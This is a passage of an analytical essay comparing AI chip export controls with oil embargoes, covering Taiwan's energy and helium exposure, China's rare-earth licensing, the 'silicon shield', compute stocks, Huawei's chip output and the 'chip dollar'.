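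Taiwan kept the power on by buying LNG from elsewhere. Some of the replacement cargoes had been bound for Japan and South Korea, which Simorre says reportedly cooperated because they wanted chip production to continue. The state gas importer expected to pay about $6.5 billion extra for oil and gas by the summer. In May, Bloomberg's *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026) reported the government's statement that there had been no shortages of electricity or oil.

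A helium shortage looked more dangerous, because helium has no substitute at a reasonable cost. Other governments made the shortage worse by protecting their own users. Russia restricted exports in April, and China imposed a temporary ban on July 10 (Hsiao, *China's temporary helium export ban*, 2026). In October the US Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials (St. John, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, 2026).

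Even so, the big chipmakers kept working. In April, TSMC told Simorre that it saw "no significant impact at this stage". TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* found little effect on chipmakers' costs and noted that TSMC recycles 80 to 90 percent of its helium. By July the United States had become the leading helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). In Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (November 2026), the chemist Sophia Hayes said she had not heard of any companies shutting plants. Smaller chipmakers without recycling had a harder time, and a Taiwanese analyst told Simorre that soaring helium prices were cutting some of these companies' profit margins.

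Helium has no good substitute, but helium from other suppliers could replace Qatar's. This matters when listing chokepoints in the chip supply chain, because an irreplaceable material can still have replaceable suppliers.

### How a blockade of Taiwan would differ

Like the Hormuz closure, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan would hurt buyers whatever their policy, including buyers in China. But when Hormuz closed, other oil producers could send more oil, and Saudi Arabia had a pipeline to the Red Sea. TSMC's nearest rivals have only 5.9 and 5.4 percent of the foundry market, so other chipmakers could not replace a comparable share of Taiwan's output.

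Chips are light enough to export by air, so stopping cargo ships might not directly stop chip exports. Cutting off Taiwan's fuel would do more damage. The island imports about 96 percent of its energy and generates roughly half of its electricity from LNG. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says TSMC alone uses almost 10 percent of Taiwan's power. CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge* says Taiwan's crude oil reserves would last 140 days but its LNG reserves only 12, and that China could cut off energy through a quarantine or blockade without invading.

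Taiwan's success in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that it could withstand a blockade. It lost one major supplier while ships from Australia and the United States could still reach its ports. A blockade would stop those ships too, and neither money nor friendly neighbours would help much unless someone was willing to break the blockade.

### China's rare-earth licences

China can also retaliate against the chip controls by withholding rare earths. It has about 90 percent of the world's refining capacity for these metals and makes nearly all the magnets that use them, according to Camba. In April 2025 it imposed licensing on seven rare earths in response to American tariffs and semiconductor controls. On October 9 it extended the licensing to more elements, processing technology and magnet parts. The new rules also covered foreign producers that used Chinese materials or equipment, much as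 American rules cover foreign chips made with American tools.

Camba argues that this differs from 1973 in three ways. The first is that the United States and the Soviet Union had separate economies during the oil crisis, whereas the United States and China depend on each other. The comparison should instead be with the Arab producers, who imposed the embargo and relied on Western companies to ship and sell their oil.

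His second point is stronger. Oil producers controlled a raw material, while China's advantage lies in processing, so opening a mine elsewhere doesn't help if the ore still has to go to a Chinese refinery. Camba goes too far when he says stockpiles cannot mitigate the resulting bottlenecks. A stock of finished magnets would keep a factory running for a while, and he reports that Japan has been adding to its stockpiles.

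The third difference is that China can restrict supply through licensing. The Arab producers had to declare their targets publicly, but a Chinese licensing office can quietly delay one company's shipment, approve another's, and ask both how they will use the metals.

It also got results quickly. A truce suspended the American ownership rule just three weeks after the October announcement. Arab producers kept their embargo on the United States for five months without winning their main demand. But Beijing had asked for much less than OAPEC did, and the suspended rule was only a month old.

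The truce did not cover the April controls on the first seven metals or settle the larger dispute. Pham and Scholten described the next Trump-Xi summit, in May 2026, as inconclusive, with no concrete framework for tariffs or export controls. Both suspensions were due to end by November 10, 2026, so the rules are now back in force unless the two governments extended the suspensions.

### Does chip dependence deter war?

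Some writers call Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield". They argue that China will not attack, because it would lose the chips its own economy needs, and that the United States would defend the island because its economy needs them too.

Pham and Scholten agree that chips deter war but think this account is wrong about how. An invader who captures an oil field gets the oil, which is why Japan seized the fields in what is now Indonesia during the Second World War. They argue that TSMC's factories would also be a reason to invade if the company could make advanced chips from Taiwanese inputs alone. But it needs Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American software, and an invader would lose access to all of them. They therefore attribute the deterrence to the whole network of suppliers. They consider trade on its own a weaker restraint, noting that Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and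 managed to redirect its energy exports.

This is a good argument that China could not profit from capturing the factories, but it is less convincing as a reason why a government that wants the island for other reasons would be deterred. In his Taiwan News column, Smith cited China's then-current zero-Covid policy and its crackdown on technology companies as evidence that Xi will damage the economy when he has other priorities. Smith also argued that a war would bring sanctions and cut off seaborne imports, which would be disastrous for China with or without Taiwanese chips. If so, losing the chips would add to harm that is already enormous, and might not change the decision.

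American export controls also weaken the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry. Pham and Scholten cite the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory that dependence on trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect the trade to continue. Each new restriction gives China's leaders less reason to expect that. A China that cannot buy the best AI chips also has less to lose if TSMC stops making them, while Nvidia and its American customers would lose their main source. China still buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan, so some of the protection remains.

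Some Americans have proposed making sure China could never use the factories. Kumar describes a US Army journal article that advocated bombing them after an invasion, and contingency plans to evacuate TSMC's engineers. If Pham and Scholten are right that the factories would be useless without foreign supplies, bombing them would deny China very little and destroy factories that the rest of the world might get back.

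## Where chips behave differently from oil

An oil importer that loses its supply runs short once it has burned its stored oil. A country that can no longer buy AI chips still has the ones it bought earlier, and most of them will keep working for years. In economists' terms, oil consumption is a flow, measured in barrels a day, while a country's compute, the processing power it can use to train and run AI models, is a stock built up by past purchases.

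### What a cutoff takes away

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, roughly an eighth of the world's total. About 900,000 of those are Chinese-made. Chinese buyers imported about 460,000 legally and 450,000 through smugglers, and companies rent about another million abroad. The estimate is rough, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, and it doesn't subtract chips that have burned out.

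If all foreign supply stopped tomorrow, China would lose the million it rents and keep the other 1.8 million. Renting is therefore the part of the chip trade most like a flow of oil.

A short chip embargo would do little damage. Suppose a country's stock of compute normally doubles every year and it misses five months of deliveries, the length of the Arab embargo on the United States. It ends up with about 25 percent less compute than it would have had, but no less than it started with. Chip controls have to last for years to open a large gap, whereas losing oil can hurt within weeks.

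Concessions on chips are also hard to reverse because chips are durable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so those sales would roughly double the stock that ChinaTalk estimates. Washington could stop the sales the next year, but China would still have the chips, whereas oil sold during a pause in an embargo would be used up.

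### Chips have no world price

Oil has benchmark prices and a futures market, so a decision in one capital can change what buyers pay everywhere within hours. Ke counts this among the main sources of oil's power. AI chips have no benchmark price with comparable reach. Nvidia negotiates contracts with its large customers, and the differences between its chips and its rivals' matter more for some jobs than others.

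In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (September 2026), Somala of Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300, at roughly $40,000, with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which he assumes will cost about $20,000. The Nvidia chip does 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar. But the two are equal in memory bandwidth per dollar, which often limits how fast a chip can produce a model's answers. Whether the Huawei chip is reasonable value could therefore depend on what the customer uses it for. Huawei's less mature software widens the gap in practice.

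The lack of a common price for chips changes whom a cutoff hurts. The 1973 production cut left every importer bidding for less oil. When Washington stops Nvidia from selling a chip to China, Nvidia can sell it to someone else, so other buyers may get their chips sooner.

The seller may not suffer much either, unlike the Arab producers who gave up revenue in 1967. American toolmakers replaced their lost Chinese business with sales to customers elsewhere within a few quarters, according to an industry analysis quoted in *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, an early 2025 brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group. But that happened during a boom, and in a glut they would not be able to replace the sales that the government forbids.

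Fears about the chip supply show up in share prices instead. Ke notes that Nvidia's shares rose about 30 percent on the morning of November 23, 2026, when its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, although the chip supply had not changed.

### Spare capacity takes years to build

Oil producers with spare capacity can bring it into use within weeks, according to Ke, while a leading-edge chip factory takes years and tens of billions of dollars to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there around the end of 2024, even though it already knew how to make the chips. In the 1960s Texas could hold back oil cheaply by leaving it in the ground, whereas an idle chip factory is full of expensive machines that are going out of date.

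Chip factories can switch between products, which provides some hidden capacity. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that China's SMIC could process 60,000 silicon wafers a month on its advanced lines in 2026. If SMIC and Huawei used all their advanced capacity for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, they could make tens of millions of processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) a year.

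But this would take capacity away from phones and other products, and each processor would still need memory. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory as the main limit on Huawei's production, so extra capacity for processors would be of little use without more memory.

### Stockpiles fall behind

Oil that a government put in storage in 1980 would still be useful today, but a stored chip loses value because newer chips do more for the same money. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3 times a year. At that rate, a buyer could match the computing power of a $100 million stockpile five years later for about $27 million. Older chips also use more electricity for the same work.

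Huawei stockpiled Samsung's high-bandwidth memory before American restrictions took effect, but most of it is an older type that doesn't fit the new 950DT chip. Epoch AI expects Huawei to put what remains into the previous model, the 910C, and to use it up in 2026. The stockpile kept production going for a while but tied some of it to an old design.

### An example with 100 units of compute

Suppose two rivals each have 100 units of compute. The first doubles its stock every year, while the second can't buy any more chips and loses 20 percent of its stock a year to breakdowns. After two years the first has 400 units and the second has 100 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 64. The first then has 6.25 times as much compute, which makes the policy of denying chips to the second look like a success.

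These numbers leave out better algorithms, which let developers train an equally capable model with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The researchers scored models on a common scale of capability, measured how much the score rose with added compute within families of models trained by the same method, and attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better algorithms.

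After two years of sixfold annual gains, each unit can do 36 times as much work. The cut-off rival can now do work that would have taken 64 × 36 = 2,304 units at the start, while the leader can do the work of 14,400. The leader can still do 6.25 times as much as the rival, but the rival can do 23 times as much as it could at the start.

Denial can therefore succeed at keeping a rival behind and fail at keeping it from a particular capability. Suppose that a dangerous capability requires 1,000 of the original units. Each rival reaches it after t years, where g is the yearly growth in what its compute can do:

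t = ln(1,000/100) / ln(g)

With sixfold algorithmic gains, g is 2 × 6 = 12 for the leader and 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 for its rival. The leader gets there in about 11 months and the rival in about 18, so a complete cutoff gives the leader a lead of six to seven months.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Rival's compute after two years, in original units | Delay in reaching 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | Never gets there |
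| 3 times | 576 | 16 months |
| 6 times | 2,304 | 6.5 months |
| 20 times | 25,600 | 2.5 months |

All of these rates are within the range Ho and colleagues give, from no gain to fiftyfold, though they call their estimate highly uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a narrower range of twofold to sixfold a year. Any gain above 1.25-fold a year is enough to make up for the 20 percent loss of chips.

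The delay is longer for harder goals. At sixfold gains, a capability that required 10,000 original units would take the rival about 13 months longer to reach than the leader. That delay could matter a great deal, but only if the leader used the time to prepare defences.

The example also assumes that both sides get the same algorithms. If the leader kept its best methods secret and its rival gained only threefold a year, the lead after two years would be 25 to 1. Scarcity could instead narrow the lead by pushing engineers to use chips more efficiently. ICLE describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek, working with H800 chips that had slower connections, set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each to manage communication between chips.

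Ho and colleagues also assume that algorithms help equally at every scale, which they didn't have enough data to test. If the best new methods work only in very large training runs, a country with little compute will benefit less from them.

The absolute level of computing power matters most for controls meant to stop Chinese companies from training models useful for weapons or cyberattacks. A limit set in units of hardware gets weaker every year unless officials lower it. The relative gap matters more for how much AI each country can run at once, because even if both had identical models, the leader could run about six times as many copies.

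### How oil importers adapted

Nothing in the oil economy improved sixfold in a year. A 1975 American law required carmakers to roughly double the fuel economy of new cars by 1985. The same law created the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. Members of the International Energy Agency also agreed to hold emergency stocks and share oil in a crisis.

New supply came from Alaska and the North Sea, where companies had found oil before the embargo but could now sell it for far more. After a second price shock in 1979, demand fell as well. Saudi Arabia cut its output deeply to support the price but gave up in 1985, and the price fell by more than half within months in 1986. Importers had needed about twelve years to end the exporters' control of the market.

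Some of the adaptation took even longer. Al-Ubaydli (*In the Gulf as in the US, crises can remove barriers*, 2024) traces the American shale industry to research the government funded after the embargo, and says shale oil became profitable about 30 years later. American crude output nearly doubled between 2010 and 2015.

*Do Export Controls Pay Off in the Long Term?* concludes from such cases that withholding natural resources has a visible effect only in the short term. It adds the example of Russian gas. European prices peaked at 345 euros per megawatt-hour in August 2022, when Russia shut its main pipeline to Germany, and were about 80 percent lower by early January. Europe had stored gas, bought more from Norway, Algeria, Qatar and the United States, and had a warm winter.

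This conclusion doesn't transfer easily to advanced chips. High oil prices made drilling more profitable for everyone, and the Arab producers couldn't stop Britain from drilling in the North Sea. The United States and its allies restrict both the chips and the machines China would need to make its own, as if the Arab producers had also held a monopoly on drilling rigs in 1973.

### China's replacement chips

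Chinese companies supplied about 1.65 million of the 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025, or 41 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Nvidia had 55 percent, down from the 95 percent it says it had before US export restrictions. But market share can rise because a main competitor has left, so output is a better measure of Chinese companies' progress.

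Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. About a third of Huawei's chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

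Estimates of the quality of Huawei's chips differ. Epoch AI says Huawei's best chip has about half the arithmetic performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* puts the 950PR, which has the same processor, between the H100 and the H200. Number formats probably explain much of the difference. The Huawei processor is half as fast as an H100 when both use 8-bit numbers. But it also supports 4-bit numbers, which the H100 does not, and with those it is roughly as fast as the H100 is with 8-bit numbers.

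Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei has brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months but admits it can't make enough chips to meet demand. Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, because SMIC can't get the machines it needs to pack transistors as densely as TSMC.

The Council on Foreign Relations says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That looks too strong. On Epoch AI's figures, Huawei would need a thirteenfold increase to reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output. After a hundredfold increase, it would fall short of half only if Nvidia's own output had grown more than sevenfold. Still, even a thirteenfold increase by 2027 is very unlikely.

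### Do the controls buy time or speed up a rival?

Critics of the controls argue that they give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. A Chinese AI company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, and its money and engineers help improve Huawei's products. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chip development has sped up as American controls have tightened, and that scarcity has probably encouraged more efficient models.

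That timing is weak evidence of cause, since Beijing had made chip self-sufficiency a national goal by 2015, years before the AI chip controls. Beijing also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 when Washington allowed the sales. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill. A captive market gives it more money to invest, but more customers won't help it make chips this year if it lacks the memory.

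Ben Thompson, a technology analyst whose views ICLE summarises, would let China buy finished chips but keep tight controls on the machines that make them. This would reduce Chinese demand for Huawei's chips without helping SMIC catch up. It would also let China build a large stock of compute, which supporters of chip controls want to prevent.

Much of this dispute is about when very powerful AI will arrive. In early 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expected it by 2026 or 2027. If he is roughly right, China will be short of chips in the years that matter most, and a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2035 is a small drawback by comparison. If it takes a decade or more, which is how ICLE describes the sceptics' scenario, China may have its own advanced machines by then, and the United States will have given up both the revenue and the leverage.

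Epoch AI's forecast favours the supporters until about 2030. After that, the case depends on whether China can build its own extreme ultraviolet machines, which Epoch AI doesn't expect before then. An early date doesn't settle the argument, because a lead of several months is decisive only if the leader can do something lasting with it, such as using its AI to speed up research and extend the lead. Otherwise, its rival will soon have the same capability and a stronger reason not to depend on American chips again.

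### The "chip dollar"

In November 2026, Deutsche Bank reported that the world's chip exports had overtaken its oil and gas exports in value. In the four quarters to March 2026, chip exports were about $1.61 trillion and oil and gas exports about $1.53 trillion. For the four quarters to June, the totals were $1.60 trillion and $1.47 trillion, according to 财联社's *美元升值背后* (2026), a Chinese news report. The gap widened because oil and gas exports, with the Strait of Hormuz largely closed, fell more than chip exports did.

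Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank suggested that people might now need to think about the "chip dollar" as they once did about the petrodollar. From 1974, Saudi Arabia put much of its oil income into American government debt. *Forget petrodollars, 'chip-dollars' show U.S. power now flows from tech dominance* (Ma, 2026) describes a similar flow from Asia's chip exporters, except that the money goes mainly into American shares. Some of it helps pay for data centres, whose operators then buy more chips.

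Export value is useful for comparing chips and oil as sources of money for the United States. It is much less useful for predicting the effects of a cutoff, because it doesn't measure how badly buyers would suffer without the goods. Chip exports are also easier than oil exports to count more than once, since a chip can cross a border after fabrication, again after packaging and again inside a circuit board.

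An oil shortage quickly raises the cost of transport, heating and manufacturing, and households pay more for fuel and for goods that move by truck. If deliveries of AI chips stopped, existing data centres would keep running and their customers could go on using the same models. Construction of new data centres would suffer first. Chips make up more than half of a data centre's capital cost, by Deutsche Bank's estimate, so a long halt would cut investment sharply and probably bring down technology companies' share prices.

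A chip shortage could cause a recession, but by reducing investment and wealth rather than by suddenly raising the cost of living. It would require a general loss of supply, such as from a war over Taiwan. A licence rule that keeps AI chips from Chinese buyers leaves other countries' supplies largely intact.

Deutsche Bank's total covers every kind of chip, and a shortage of ordinary ones can spread more like an oil shortage. In 2021, carmakers around the world stopped production lines because they couldn't get enough inexpensive chips, and used-car prices in the United States rose sharply.
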